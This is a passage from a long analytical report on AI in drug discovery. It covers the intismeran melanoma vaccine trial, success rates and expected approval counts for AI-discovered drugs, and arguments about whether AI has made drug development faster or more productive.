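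The detailed results came out on 22 October. Merck (2026) reported a hazard ratio of 0.58 for recurrence or death (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75), a 42% reduction in risk with intismeran. After two years, an estimated 82.2% of patients on the combination were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0% on pembrolizumab alone, according to EconoTimes' *INTerpath-001 Results Show 42% Lower Risk of Melanoma Recurrence or Death* (2026). That difference amounts to about one additional patient for every eight who received intismeran.

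The two groups did equally well for the first six months. After that, the hazard ratio was 0.42, a 58% lower risk, compared with a 42% reduction over the whole trial. Jane Healy, who heads early oncology development at Merck, told MarketWatch that the immune system needs time to learn its targets. Her explanation is plausible, and the companies had planned the analysis in advance. But the later ratio leaves out everyone whose cancer returned early, so the 42% reduction is the fairer summary of what a new patient can expect.

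A Phase 3 result this close to the Phase 2 result is unusual, since early estimates tend to shrink in larger trials. Georgina Long, who led the trial, said in a statement that the results could bring "a foundational shift" in treating earlier-stage melanoma (quoted in Steinzor, 2026, *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*).

Moderna's shares fell 17.6% that day, although Gardner (2026), in *Moderna, Merck shares fall on eagerly anticipated cancer vaccine results*, wrote that the data had met Wall Street's expectations. Trung Huynh of RBC Capital Markets told investors that approval seemed likely but commercial success much less likely. Huynh argued that giving immunotherapy before surgery works about as well and may cost far less. Daniel Olson, an oncologist at a hospital taking part in other intismeran trials, replied that doctors could not have done this for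 the trial's patients, who learned the stage of their cancer only after surgery. The disagreement matters more for sales than for approval, because the FDA does not consider price when deciding whether to approve a drug.

### The application to the FDA

In August the companies planned to talk to regulators about applying for approval, Dermatology Times reported. They are not known to have announced an FDA application since. The agency gave intismeran a "breakthrough therapy" designation in 2023, which entitles the companies to closer advice, and it could well grant a priority review. If it does, an application at the end of 2026 would lead to a decision around August 2027, several months after the one on zasocitinib, unless the FDA moved faster than usual.

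The FDA will probably have to examine intismeran's algorithm itself. With most AI-designed drugs, the software is used only before human trials begin, and every patient gets the same molecule. But intismeran's software runs again for each patient to select mutations, and a bad selection could make that patient's treatment useless. The published Phase 2b report calls it a "deterministic machine learning" algorithm, meaning that the same tumour data always produce the same selection, which makes it easier to check. Moderna hopes the algorithm will improve as it learns from more patients' results, but an updated version would choose different mutations from the version used in the trials, so the FDA might want evidence that the change was safe.

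### Is intismeran AI-designed?

Intismeran fits the usual definition of an AI-designed drug fairly well if the definition is taken literally. Machine-learning software decides which fragments each patient's mRNA encodes, and those fragments direct the immune attack. The software also chooses each patient's targets, so the wider label "AI-discovered" fits too. ASCO AI in Oncology calls the treatment "machine learning–designed" in its headline but notes that the companies' August announcement did not mention AI.

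The case against the label is that people designed nearly everything that stays the same from patient to patient, including the form of the mRNA, the fat droplets and the plan of treatment. The software also picks the fragments from a list derived from the tumour, which is closer to screening than to generating a molecule. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) calls the trial perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, but describes that use as making decisions for individual patients rather than developing a drug. It also says that the patients receive "an existing medicine", which is true of Keytruda but not of intismeran.

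"AI-personalised" would be a more accurate label for intismeran. If a tracker must use an existing label, "AI-designed" fits intismeran at least as well as it fits zasocitinib, because nobody disputes that a learned model determines part of the finished intismeran molecule.

However, INTerpath-001 does not show how much the AI contributed, because the comparison group received no vaccine. To measure the software's share of the benefit, researchers would have to compare intismeran with a vaccine whose mutations were chosen by a simpler rule, such as picking those in the tumour's most abundant proteins. If the two worked equally well, the benefit would be due to the mRNA technology. Moderna and Merck are also testing intismeran in lung, bladder and kidney cancer. Kidney tumours usually have far fewer mutations than melanomas, so the software has fewer to choose from, but those trials were not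 designed to isolate its effect either.

Intismeran is not yet approved, so it does not change the count of approved AI-designed drugs, which is zero. If the FDA approves it in 2027, whether the count stays at zero will depend on whether choosing a drug's contents qualifies as designing it.

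## How often AI-discovered drugs succeed in trials, and how many approvals to expect by now

The number of approvals means little unless we know how many AI-discovered drugs have entered trials and roughly when. Zero approvals would be a dismal record if a thousand had entered trials in 2010, but if they had all entered last month, it would be too early to expect any.

### Counting the drugs in trials

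By 1 December 2025, 63 companies had taken 117 "AI-enabled" drugs into human trials. This is the best-documented recent count, and it comes from *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets* by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues. They presented it at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), though they describe their analysis as industry-wide. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports their main figures.

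The larger figure, usually given as "over 173", is harder to trace. IntuitionLabs found it in a July 2026 article by Medspark, a site that follows the industry, while Live in the Future's *173 AI-Designed Drugs Are Now in Human Trials* (2026) credits another site, humAI.blog. No list of the 173 drugs has been found. Medspark also wrote that the number had surged from "roughly two dozen in late 2023", which is probably a mistake. Researchers at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) counted 67 AI-discovered drugs in trials at that time. They also found that 24 had completed Phase 1, which may be the source of Medspark's figure.

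| Date | Drugs | How far they had got |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 75 had entered trials since 2015, and 67 were still in them | 45 in Phase 1, 19 in Phase 2, 2 in Phase 3 |
| 1 December 2025 | 117 had entered trials | 60 had completed Phase 1, 8 had completed Phase 2 |
| Early 2026 | "Over 173" in clinical development | About 94 in Phase 1, 56 in Phase 2, 15 in Phase 3 |

The 2023 split comes from *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?*, an online essay that draws on BCG's analysis. The 2026 split, usually credited to a tracker called Healthcare Discovery, is approximate and adds up to 165.

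The counts of 117 and 173 may differ because they use different units. Haque and colleagues counted 117 drugs that had entered interventional trials, in which researchers give people a treatment. The figure of 173 is for "programmes", and one drug that a company is trying in three diseases can count as three programmes. IntuitionLabs attributes the gap to definitions instead. "AI-enabled" covers any use of machine learning to find a target, design a molecule or improve a trial, while trackers that count "AI-designed" drugs are supposed to be stricter. That should make the "AI-enabled" count the larger of the two, but it is the smaller.

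The larger figure appears alongside a claim that 15 to 20 drugs would reach Phase 3 or other pivotal trials during 2026. Delphi Digital's *The AI-Designed Drug Pipeline* repeats this claim for investors, but it seems inconsistent with the ASCO data. If only eight drugs had completed Phase 2 by December 2025, two or three would normally go on to Phase 3. A few companies skip Phase 2, as Generate did, but about a dozen drugs would have to skip it for the total to reach even 15.

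Depending on the count used, AI-discovered drugs make up between 1.1% and 1.6% of the 10,501 new medicines that the Government of Canada's *Meds Pipeline Monitor 2026* found in clinical development worldwide in August 2025. The FDA approves about 47 novel drugs in a normal year, so the same share of approvals would be one every year or two. That estimate is too high for now, because few AI-discovered drugs have got past Phase 2.

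### The BCG analysis

Most statements about the success of AI-discovered drugs go back to one paper, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024). It reported a success rate of 80% to 90% in Phase 1 and about 40% in Phase 2. Jayatunga and colleagues interpreted these results to mean that AI is very good at designing or identifying molecules with the properties a drug needs.

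The BCG team screened the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotech companies, those built around AI, and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, the team used a broad definition that included small molecules, biological products and vaccines discovered by AI, existing drugs repurposed by AI, and compounds against targets chosen by AI. About half of the studies were in cancer.

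Only some of the 75 had finished a phase by the December 2023 cut-off. The table gives the raw numbers, each with an exact binomial 95% confidence interval. For the industry, it lists the historical averages usually compared with the BCG results, then Citeline's figures.

| | Succeeded | Rate | 95% interval | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 87.5% | 68% to 97% | 40–65%; Citeline 47% |
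| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% | About 40%; Citeline 28% |

The Phase 1 result is unlikely to be luck, since even the bottom of the interval is above the historical range. The advantage would be much smaller, though, against the Phase 1 pass rate of about 70% in the FDA's guide. The Phase 2 result is too uncertain to show whether AI helps or hurts. It is consistent with AI either doubling or halving the industry's success rate, which Citeline puts at 28%. If AI made no difference, ten drugs would still produce four or more successes about 30% of the time.

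Readers have drawn different conclusions from those ten drugs because they compared the 40% success rate with different benchmarks. Jayatunga and colleagues called it comparable to the historical average. The data firm PitchBook counted it as an improvement over the current industry average of 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*.

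### What has come out since

The best newer evidence, the IQVIA Institute's comparison from May 2026, is less favourable to AI in Phase 1 than the older evidence. Roland gives a Phase 1 success rate of 75% for AI-enabled programmes at small companies over the latest three years. In Phase 2 these programmes did about as well as their peers, and too few had been through Phase 3 to analyse.

IQVIA's 75% is a better number to use than BCG's 87.5%, because its analysts checked that each programme had really used AI and compared the results with those of other companies of similar size instead of an industry-wide average. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two figures in such small groups. Roland warns that IQVIA's group is small too, but doesn't give its size in the summary.

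The ASCO analysis is newer than BCG's but doesn't provide a success rate. In it, 51% of drugs had completed Phase 1 and 7% had completed Phase 2, but a drug can complete a trial and fail it. Many of the rest were still in progress. Its count of eight completed Phase 2 programmes is lower than the ten BCG had found two years earlier, so the two teams must have used different rules about which drugs to include or what "completed" means.

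Insilico had good reason to be optimistic, but its 2025 paper on rentosertib said that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase 2 about as often as others. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a review, concluded that AI-discovered compounds progress through trials at rates similar to those of conventional ones, but that it was too early to be definite. *Computer-aided drug discovery* warns against taking its table of AI drugs in trials as evidence of better success rates. Such reviews are useful as expert opinion, but many cite the BCG paper, so even a dozen of them may rest on the same two samples, of 24 and ten drugs.

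Some drugs have also failed in early trials since BCG's cut-off. Schrödinger stopped developing the cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths in Phase 1. IntuitionLabs reports that Verge's ALS drug, VRG50635, missed the efficacy endpoint of its Phase 1b trial, and that a blood protein the company used to measure the drug's effect rose when it should have fallen. Many results like these would make a Phase 1 success rate near 90% hard to sustain.

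### How far to trust the Phase 1 advantage

Companies decide for themselves whether to call a drug AI-discovered, and they are more likely to publicise the ones that do well. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* criticises the BCG data on both counts, since much of it came from company disclosures instead of independent registries. When a company drops a drug without announcing it, outsiders may keep listing it as "in Phase 1" for years. BCG had 45 drugs in Phase 1 at the end of 2023. If companies had already dropped ten of them, counting those as failures would have made the success rate 21 out of 34, or 62%, which is inside the historical range. IQVIA's checks address the labelling problem, but they probably miss some drugs that were dropped without an announcement.

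Repurposed drugs may also have raised BCG's figure. People have usually taken these drugs before, so few are likely to prove intolerable in Phase 1. They dominated the AI pipeline before 2020 but made up only about 15% of it by 2023, according to *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*, a summary of the paper. Drugs that had finished a phase by 2023 had mostly started early, so the 24 probably included a larger share of repurposed drugs than the 2023 pipeline did.

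A related objection is that most AI programmes work on established biology and familiar chemistry, where unexpected safety problems are less common, as Bender and colleagues point out in work cited by *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. A conventional company that stuck to such targets would also do well in Phase 1. The BCG team seems to have considered this, since the summary lists well-validated targets among the possible reasons for the high rate. IQVIA's comparison with similar companies helps only if those companies chose equally familiar targets, which is doubtful. Without adjusting for how familiar the targets and chemistry were, nobody can say how much of the difference is due to AI.

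Success rates can be biased in either direction by how analysts count drugs dropped for business reasons. Bristol Myers Squibb dropped EXS4318, a drug designed by Exscientia, in October 2025 during a round of cost-cutting. Counting that as a failure makes AI look worse at chemistry than it is, but leaving it out tilts the comparison with the industry in AI's favor, because the usual industry averages include such stops. According to the summary of the BCG paper, Phase 1 failures often came from business decisions.

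Even a real advantage in Phase 1 would be weak evidence that the drugs help patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that this depends mainly on the target. Santoro (2026), writing in ProMarket, an economics site, says AI has "largely conquered" the problem of bad molecules while barely touching that of bad targets. The data fit the point about targets, but "largely conquered" is too generous, given the failures of DSP-1181, EXS-21546 and SGR-2921.

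Roland reasonably replies that the Phase 2 success rate for AI programmes is no lower than that of their peers. If AI were only pushing weak drugs through Phase 1, more of them should fail in Phase 2. When more drugs pass Phase 1 and the same share pass Phase 2, more reach Phase 3.

Supporters also argue that the results are out of date. A drug that had finished Phase 2 by 2023 probably came from software written before 2020, and the tools have improved a great deal since. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, a short note for BCG, Jayanth expects AI to help more in Phases 2 and 3 as companies invest in finding and checking targets. That may well happen, but trials of drugs made with the newest software can't confirm it for several years.

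### From phase rates to a chance of approval

Multiplying Citeline's success rates for the three phases and the FDA review gives a 6.7% chance of approval for a drug entering Phase 1. The table estimates the chance for AI-discovered drugs the same way, but it uses Citeline's industry rates for Phase 3 and the review because there are too few AI-discovered drugs to measure their own. The lower AI estimate uses IQVIA's 75% for Phase 1 and assumes that "on par" in Phase 2 means Citeline's 28%. The higher estimate uses BCG's figures for both phases.

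| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Review | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional drugs | 47% | 28% | 55% | 92% | 6.7% |
| AI, lower estimate | 75% | 28% (assumed) | 55% (assumed) | 92% (assumed) | 10.6% |
| AI, higher estimate | 87.5% | 40% | 55% (assumed) | 92% (assumed) | 17.7% |

BCG did a similar calculation, also assuming ordinary success in Phase 3. According to Santoro, it found that AI raised the chance of approval from 5–10% to 9–18%. The higher estimate here is at the top of BCG's range, and it depends heavily on those ten Phase 2 drugs. Using the ends of the confidence interval for their success rate gives a chance of approval from 5% to 33%.

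Estimates of the conventional success rate also vary. IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* gives an industry-wide composite success rate of 10.8% for 2023, about the same as the lower AI estimate. Whether AI-discovered drugs appear to have an advantage can therefore depend on which AI and industry estimates are compared.

### How many approvals were due by November 2026

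ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024), a report from an American technology think tank, puts the average time from Phase 1 to approval at 10.5 years for drugs that succeed. At that pace, a drug approved by November 2026 would have entered trials by about May 2016. DSP-1181, the first AI-designed drug in human trials, entered them in 2020.

Some drugs move much faster than average, though. Estimating how many AI-discovered drugs could have been approved by now at various speeds requires a guess at when the 75 drugs in BCG's count entered trials. *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?* states that the number has roughly doubled each year since 2021. Halving 75 for each year before the end of 2023 gives about 38 at the end of 2022, 19 at the end of 2021 and nine at the end of 2020. Extending the same trend one more year gives about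 five at the end of 2019.

If *n* drugs have had enough time and each has a chance *p* of approval, the expected number of approvals is *n* × *p*, and the chance of seeing none is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The table assumes that every successful drug takes exactly the time in the first column. The three figures in each of the last two columns are based on approval chances of 6.7%, 10.6% and 17.7%.

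| Time from Phase 1 to approval | Drugs with enough time | Expected approvals | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 years | Probably none | About 0 | Near 100% |
| 7 years | 5 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | 71%, 57%, 38% |
| 6 years | 9 | 0.6, 1.0, 1.6 | 54%, 36%, 17% |
| 5 years | 19 | 1.3, 2.0, 3.4 | 27%, 12%, 2% |

The lack of approvals so far would be surprising only if AI-discovered drugs both got through trials in about half the usual time and succeeded far more often than other drugs. Even if they got through trials in six years, which is very fast for a whole group of drugs, the expected number of approvals by now would be around one.

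The weakest input is the guess about when the drugs entered trials. If their number had grown by half each year instead of doubling, about 22 would have entered trials by the end of 2020. Assuming approval takes six years from that point, the expected number of approvals would be 1.5 to 3.9, and the chance of none would be 22% at the conventional success rate and 8% at the lower AI rate. But many of those early drugs would have been repurposed. A count that includes repurposed drugs among the attempts has to include them among the successes too, and the FDA approved at least two in 2022, baricitinib for COVID-19 and Igalmi. A count limited to AI-designed molecules starts only in 2020, so fewer than nine of them would have had six years to reach approval.

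The formula also assumes that each drug succeeds or fails independently. Live in the Future points out that AI-discovered drugs often share software, training data and ways of choosing targets, so one shared flaw could cause several to fail. This makes a run of failures more likely than the table shows.

The ASCO data allow a check that doesn't depend on starting dates. Eight drugs had completed Phase 2 by December 2025. If 28% to 40% of them passed, and Citeline's rates hold for Phase 3 and FDA review, those eight would eventually produce one or two approvals:

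8 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 1.1  
8 × 0.40 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 1.6

Phase 3 and FDA review together usually take two to five years, so most drugs that recently finished Phase 2 could not have won approval by November 2026.

Live in the Future gets a much larger number, 26 approvals, by applying a 15% success rate to all 173 drugs now in trials. It finds that the chance of no approvals is practically zero. Twenty-six is an optimistic but not absurd estimate of how many will eventually succeed. It shouldn't be compared with the number of approvals so far, because most of the 173 drugs have been in trials for only a few years.

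### What zero approvals can show

The lack of approvals does not prove critics' claim that AI doesn't work. At the conventional success rate, a group of nine drugs with six years to reach approval would produce no approvals about half the time, and that result would not be taken to mean that conventional chemistry had failed. The November count also comes only four months before the FDA's decision on zasocitinib is due.

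The lack of approvals is weak evidence against the most optimistic estimate. With nine drugs and six years, that outcome is about three times as likely if AI-discovered drugs succeed at the conventional rate as at BCG's higher rate. The lack of approvals is stronger evidence against the claim that AI has already made drugs much more successful and halved their time in trials, since the chance of no approvals would then be only about 2%. Amodei's forecast is about more capable future AI, so results from drugs that entered trials in 2020 are barely relevant to it.

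The calculation isn't good news for the companies either. "It's too early" explains why there are no approvals but gives no reason to expect any, and the explanation will become less plausible with time. The median company in the ASCO analysis took 6.5 years from its founding to its first Phase 1 trial, so at the average pace a company founded in 2014 would win its first approval around 2031. On the same schedule, the 38 drugs that had entered trials by the end of 2022 would reach their expected approval dates by mid-2033. At the conventional success rate, the chance that none of them would be approved by then is about 7%. By mid-2034, when all 75 drugs would have reached those dates, the chance of no approvals would be under 1%, and "too early" would no longer be a credible explanation.

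### What a few approvals in 2027 would show

A Bloomberg opinion piece from May 2026 was headlined *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn't That Far Away* (Bloomberg Law), and Live in the Future reports that analysts give a "fully AI-designed" drug about a 60% chance of approval by the end of 2027. That figure makes sense only as a compromise between a definition that includes zasocitinib and one that excludes it. If zasocitinib counts, 60% is too low, because 92% of drugs at its stage win approval. Otherwise 60% looks much too high, since the main Phase 3 results for rentosertib are not due until 2029 and those for GB-0895 are unlikely before late 2028.

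Suppose that the FDA approves both zasocitinib and intismeran in 2027 and that trackers accept both as AI-discovered. By the end of that year, about 19 drugs would have had six years to reach approval. The chance of exactly two approvals among 19 drugs is 24% at the conventional success rate, 29% at the lower AI rate and 20% at the higher one. These chances are so close that two approvals would be almost no help in judging which rate is right. They would show that AI can contribute to an approved new medicine, but few informed critics deny that.

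The first approvals will also be unrepresentative. Drugs against proven targets get through trials faster and fail less often, so they arrive first, as zasocitinib has. Early successes therefore won't show whether AI can choose targets.

Phase 2 results will reveal the success rate of AI-discovered drugs sooner than approvals will, but not soon. By December 2025, researchers had eight completed Phase 2 programmes. They would need about 115 to distinguish a true success rate of 40% from one of 28% by the usual standards of proof (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference).

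## Whether AI has made drug development faster, cheaper or more productive

AI could help drug companies even if the drugs it designs fail as often as others, because finding candidates sooner can save money or let a company test more of them. The evidence that AI speeds up the work before human trials is fairly good, though nearly all of it comes from companies. There is little evidence so far that AI has shortened the trials, and none that the industry now gets more approved drugs for the money it spends.

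### Reaching the first human trial

The table lists the times that companies have reported for five drugs.

| Drug | Start of the measured period | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Start of the project | Candidate | Under 12 months |
| REC-7735 | First hit | Candidate | 10 months |
| ABS-101 | Target | Several promising antibodies | Just over 12 months |
| Rentosertib | Choice of target | Candidate | About 18 months |
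| Zasocitinib | Switch to a new site on a familiar target | Candidate | Under 2 years |

Early work on a drug usually takes four to five years, including animal safety tests, so it is fairer to compare that with the full time from the choice of target to the first human dose. Insilico took about 27 months to do this for rentosertib, roughly half the usual time.

According to Santoro, Insilico also reports that it spent about $2.6 million to get from the target to the candidate. That figure covers one programme that produced a candidate, so it leaves out the cost of programmes that never did, and probably most of the cost of building the software.

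Companies publicise their fastest projects, and no known independent study compares AI with conventional design on the same targets. McKinsey's *How pharma is rewriting the AI playbook* reports that drug makers have yet to see substantially shorter timelines or better success rates, even in the early stages. The companies' reports and McKinsey's finding could both be true if a few specialised companies have become much faster while the large ones have not. The ASCO analysis found that the specialised companies also spent years getting started.

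### Why trials are harder to shorten

Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who founded the drug company insitro, argued in a 2026 essay, *Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands*, that AI can remove only a small part of the time a drug spends in development. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a companion piece in insitro's newsletter, gives the calculation, which covers the period from when a company has picked its drug candidate to when the drug goes on sale.

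| Part of development | Months | Months AI could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Tests required before the first human trial | 12 | 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Opening trial sites, recruiting patients, handling data | 26 | 10.4 to 15.6 |
| Treating patients and following their health | 54 | 0 |
| FDA review | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 108 | 11.6 to 18.6 (11% to 17%) |

The total length comes from published research, but the time savings from AI are assumptions. They are generous for recruitment and paperwork, at 40% to 60% of the time, and conservative for the 54 months of treatment and follow-up, which make up half the total. The newsletter acknowledges that some of those months would also be saved if a blood test could show within weeks that a drug was working.

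The estimate also leaves out the design work, where AI has done best. Adding a time saving as large as rentosertib's would bring the total saving to roughly a quarter of the 12 or 13 years it takes to get from a target to a drug in pharmacies. That would be substantial, but less than the one-third Narasimhan of Novartis expects.

Companies use AI to run trials. Merck, for example, worked with McKinsey on software that drafts clinical study reports, the long documents that set out a trial's results. But drafting is a small part of a trial. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, told Primack and Rychlewski that he feared AI would be limited to easy tasks such as statistics and medical writing, and would not help enroll patients at hundreds of sites around the world.

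IQVIA's figures support Salehizadeh's concern, since both enrolment and clinical development as a whole took longer in 2025 than in 2024. This one-year change may only reflect which drugs happened to finish each year. Still, if AI is saving time in trials, the savings are too small or too recent to show up in the averages.

### Approved drugs per dollar

From 1950 to about 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending halved roughly every nine years, a total fall of about a hundredfold. In 2012 Jack Scannell, a former investment analyst who now runs a biotech company, named this trend Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, which describes the exponential improvement of computer chips.

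Scannell and his co-authors proposed four causes. New drugs have to improve on a growing stock of good, cheap old ones. Regulators, reflecting what the public wants, have become more cautious. Companies used to respond to problems by spending more. Researchers overestimated the benefit of testing huge numbers of compounds against isolated proteins.

The decline has since stopped. Scannell told Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that productivity had been roughly flat since 2010. Kulkarni reports in *Quantifying the ROI* that the consultancy Deloitte put the 20 largest companies' average cost of developing a drug at $2.67 billion in 2025, up 20%.

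These figures are a poor test of AI, because a drug approved in 2025 mostly reflects decisions and spending from a decade earlier. They still give a reason for caution, because approvals per dollar kept falling even as DNA sequencing, X-ray images of proteins and genetically altered mice made parts of the research far more efficient. A prediction that AI will reverse the trend needs a reason why AI will succeed where those tools did not.

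Venture capital firms have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, according to PitchBook, betting that AI will improve drug development. Large companies would spend that much on about 15 new drugs, based on Deloitte's average cost per drug. The comparison is rough because much of the money arrived recently, and some of it paid for software that its owners hope to use for many drugs.

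McKinsey counted $8.4 billion of private investment in 2025, but annual totals vary with what analysts include. McKinsey's figures imply around $4 billion for 2023, while Silicon Valley Bank counted $1.8 billion that year and $5.6 billion in 2024, according to Fortune's *Investors plunking billions of dollars into AI-focused biopharma companies* (2025).

Drug companies are spending heavily too. Bristol Myers Squibb plans to work with Nvidia to build what it calls the most powerful "AI factory" in the life sciences, following a similar investment by Eli Lilly, according to LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026). In May, Incyte expanded a partnership with Genesis Molecular AI that could be worth more than $1 billion. GEN's *Pharma races to scale AI as billions flow into drug discovery* describes this spending as "decoupled from clinical proof". The spending is evidence that companies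 expect AI to pay off, and perhaps that their chemists find it useful, but not that more drugs will work.

### The Bender Perspective

Andreas Bender and colleagues found the evidence of AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" in a peer-reviewed Perspective published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2026. Co-author David Shaywitz explained the argument in August, writing in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that AI does well when researchers have plenty of relevant data, a clear goal, and feedback that is fast, cheap and trustworthy. Protein structure prediction meets all of these conditions, but almost none of them hold for predicting whether a drug will help a patient.

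Bender and colleagues modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates at different points in drug development. Raising success rates in clinical trials had the greatest effect, especially around Phase 2. Yet much AI research is about finding molecules that bind a target, which Bender and colleagues say is partly because that is where the data are.

Binding to a biological target is not enough to make a molecule a drug. It must also treat the disease, dissolve, reach the right tissue, stay in the body long enough and do little harm. Public databases contain more than a million molecules known to act on a target, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market worldwide. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of those million molecules were never meant to be medicines. Recursion, for example, made 242 compounds to get one candidate, and the other 241 were steps along the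 way. Still, binding molecules already far outnumbered drugs before AI began producing such molecules faster.

The paper also criticises how researchers judge AI models. Of two models with the same average accuracy, one may be better at picking out the best few compounds and the other at spotting toxic ones. Which is more useful depends on the decision a team has to make. A more accurate model helps little if the team would have run the same experiments and dropped the same compounds without it.

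One objection is that AI-designed drugs have not had time to show a clinical impact. The paper replies that many of AI's supporters promised to shorten that time. This is a fair answer to those supporters, but it doesn't show that AI has failed, since few if any approvals were due by now.

### Halving early work or improving Phase 2

A small calculation shows why Bender and colleagues put so much weight on Phase 2. Suppose one company halves the time and cost of all work before human trials, about what Insilico achieved on time with rentosertib. Another raises its Phase 2 success rate by ten percentage points, from Citeline's 28% to 38%. With the other rates unchanged, the second company's chance of approval for a drug entering Phase 1 rises from 6.7% to

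0.47 × 0.38 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 9.0%

The effect on costs depends on how spending is divided among the stages of development. McKinsey estimates that trials account for about 80% of the total and early work for the other 20%. Santoro gives average costs of $4 million for a Phase 1 study, $13 million for Phase 2, and $20 million "and often far more" for Phase 3. The calculation uses these averages only to divide the 80% among the phases. The ranges in the table come from running it with Phase 3 at $20 million and at $100 million.

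| | Halve early work | Raise Phase 2 success to 38% |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals per 1,000 drugs entering Phase 1 | 67 (no change) | 90 |
| Total cost, where today's cost is 100 | 90 | 106 to 116 |
| Approvals for the same budget | 11% more | 17% to 28% more |
| Time saved on each drug | About 2 years | None |

The second company spends more because more of its drugs go on to Phase 3, but it gets more approvals per dollar. A rise of only four to six percentage points in the Phase 2 success rate would match the benefit of halving early work. The calculation doesn't include the value of patients getting a drug two years sooner, which for a fatal disease could matter more than the money.

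AstraZeneca seems to have greatly improved its success rate without crediting AI, and no AI programme has yet shown a comparable gain. The share of the company's candidates that got through Phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016, after it began checking its targets, doses and choice of patients more strictly, according to studies cited by Deep Phenotype. This is the company's own before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

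### Why a slightly better test beats a much bigger screen

In the Perspective, Scannell and co-authors trace the low success rate in Phase 2 largely to the poor predictive validity of laboratory and animal tests. Nearly every drug that fails in patients first did well in cells or animals. Scannell found that raising the correlation between a laboratory test and the outcome in patients by about 0.1 can help as much as testing a hundred times as many compounds.

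A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a company tests *N* compounds and picks the one with the highest score. If both the scores and the compounds' real quality follow a bell curve, the expected quality of the winner is

quality of the top compound = ρ × *m*(*N*)

where ρ is the correlation between the test and real quality, and *m*(*N*) is how far the highest of *N* random values typically lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 3.85 for 10,000 compounds and 4.86 for a million.

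With a correlation of 0.4, testing 10,000 compounds gives a winner about 1.54 standard deviations above average. Testing a million raises that to 1.94. Testing 10,000 with a correlation of 0.5 gives 1.93, almost the same improvement. A bigger search helps less and less because it also finds more compounds that score well by luck.

This is a problem for AI companies that speed up searches without improving the test. Scannell told Lubroth that when the biological model is bad, AI just produces wrong answers faster. But Scannell is enthusiastic about companies that first build realistic tests from human tissue or data and then use AI to run them at larger scale.

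Better tests are slow to arrive partly because companies earn little from developing them. A company can patent a molecule, but if it develops a better test for a disease, rivals can see which target it chose and pursue the same one without paying for the test. Shaywitz suggests that charities, governments and groups of companies may have to fund this work.

### Koller's case that biology is the limit

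Koller's essay focuses on an earlier step, understanding what causes disease. She divides drug discovery into finding those causes, making a molecule that acts on them, and matching the molecule to patients. AI has made the most visible progress in making molecules. But she argues that most diseases are too poorly understood for even a clever model to find cures in existing knowledge. insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype* summarises her concern as "better keys" for the "wrong locks", meaning that AI may be designing better molecules for the wrong biological targets.

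The record of failures mostly supports her. In a 2016 study of 640 new drugs that had entered late-stage trials, 54% failed. Of those failures, 57% were for lack of benefit and 17% for safety. Drugs are also about 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics links their target to the disease. Still, a drug with the right target can fail to show a benefit because too little of it reaches the diseased tissue, or because the trial is too small or enrols the wrong patients.

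Koller also points out that companies crowd around targets they already trust. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2026) counted about 13,600 drug-target pairings in the 2024 pipeline, from laboratory work to Phase 3. A quarter of those pairings involved only 37 targets, about 2% of all targets in the pipeline. The receptor that the new obesity drugs act on was the target of 208 drugs.

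The number of targets entering the pipeline for the first time fell from about 100 a year before the pandemic to about 30 in 2024, even though the pipeline nearly doubled between 2015 and 2024. The actual fall may have been smaller, because L.E.K. had to leave out about 11,000 drugs with no specified target, and companies have good reason to keep new targets secret. Companies also crowd around the same targets partly because they don't know of new ones and partly because some drugs, such as those for obesity, sell extremely well. Still, if AI had already made new targets much easier to find, the number would probably have risen.

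Koller attributes this to a shortage of the right data. Humans have about 19,400 protein-coding genes and several hundred cell types. Switching off each gene in each cell type would take roughly ten million experiments, even without varying the dose or combining two changes. Deep Phenotype estimates that existing data fall short of that by a factor of about a thousand.

Data from other species can't always fill the gap. AlphaFold could learn from proteins across all of life because they fold by the same physics, but Alzheimer's disease is much more specific to humans. Its two most widely used mouse models reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes found in patients.

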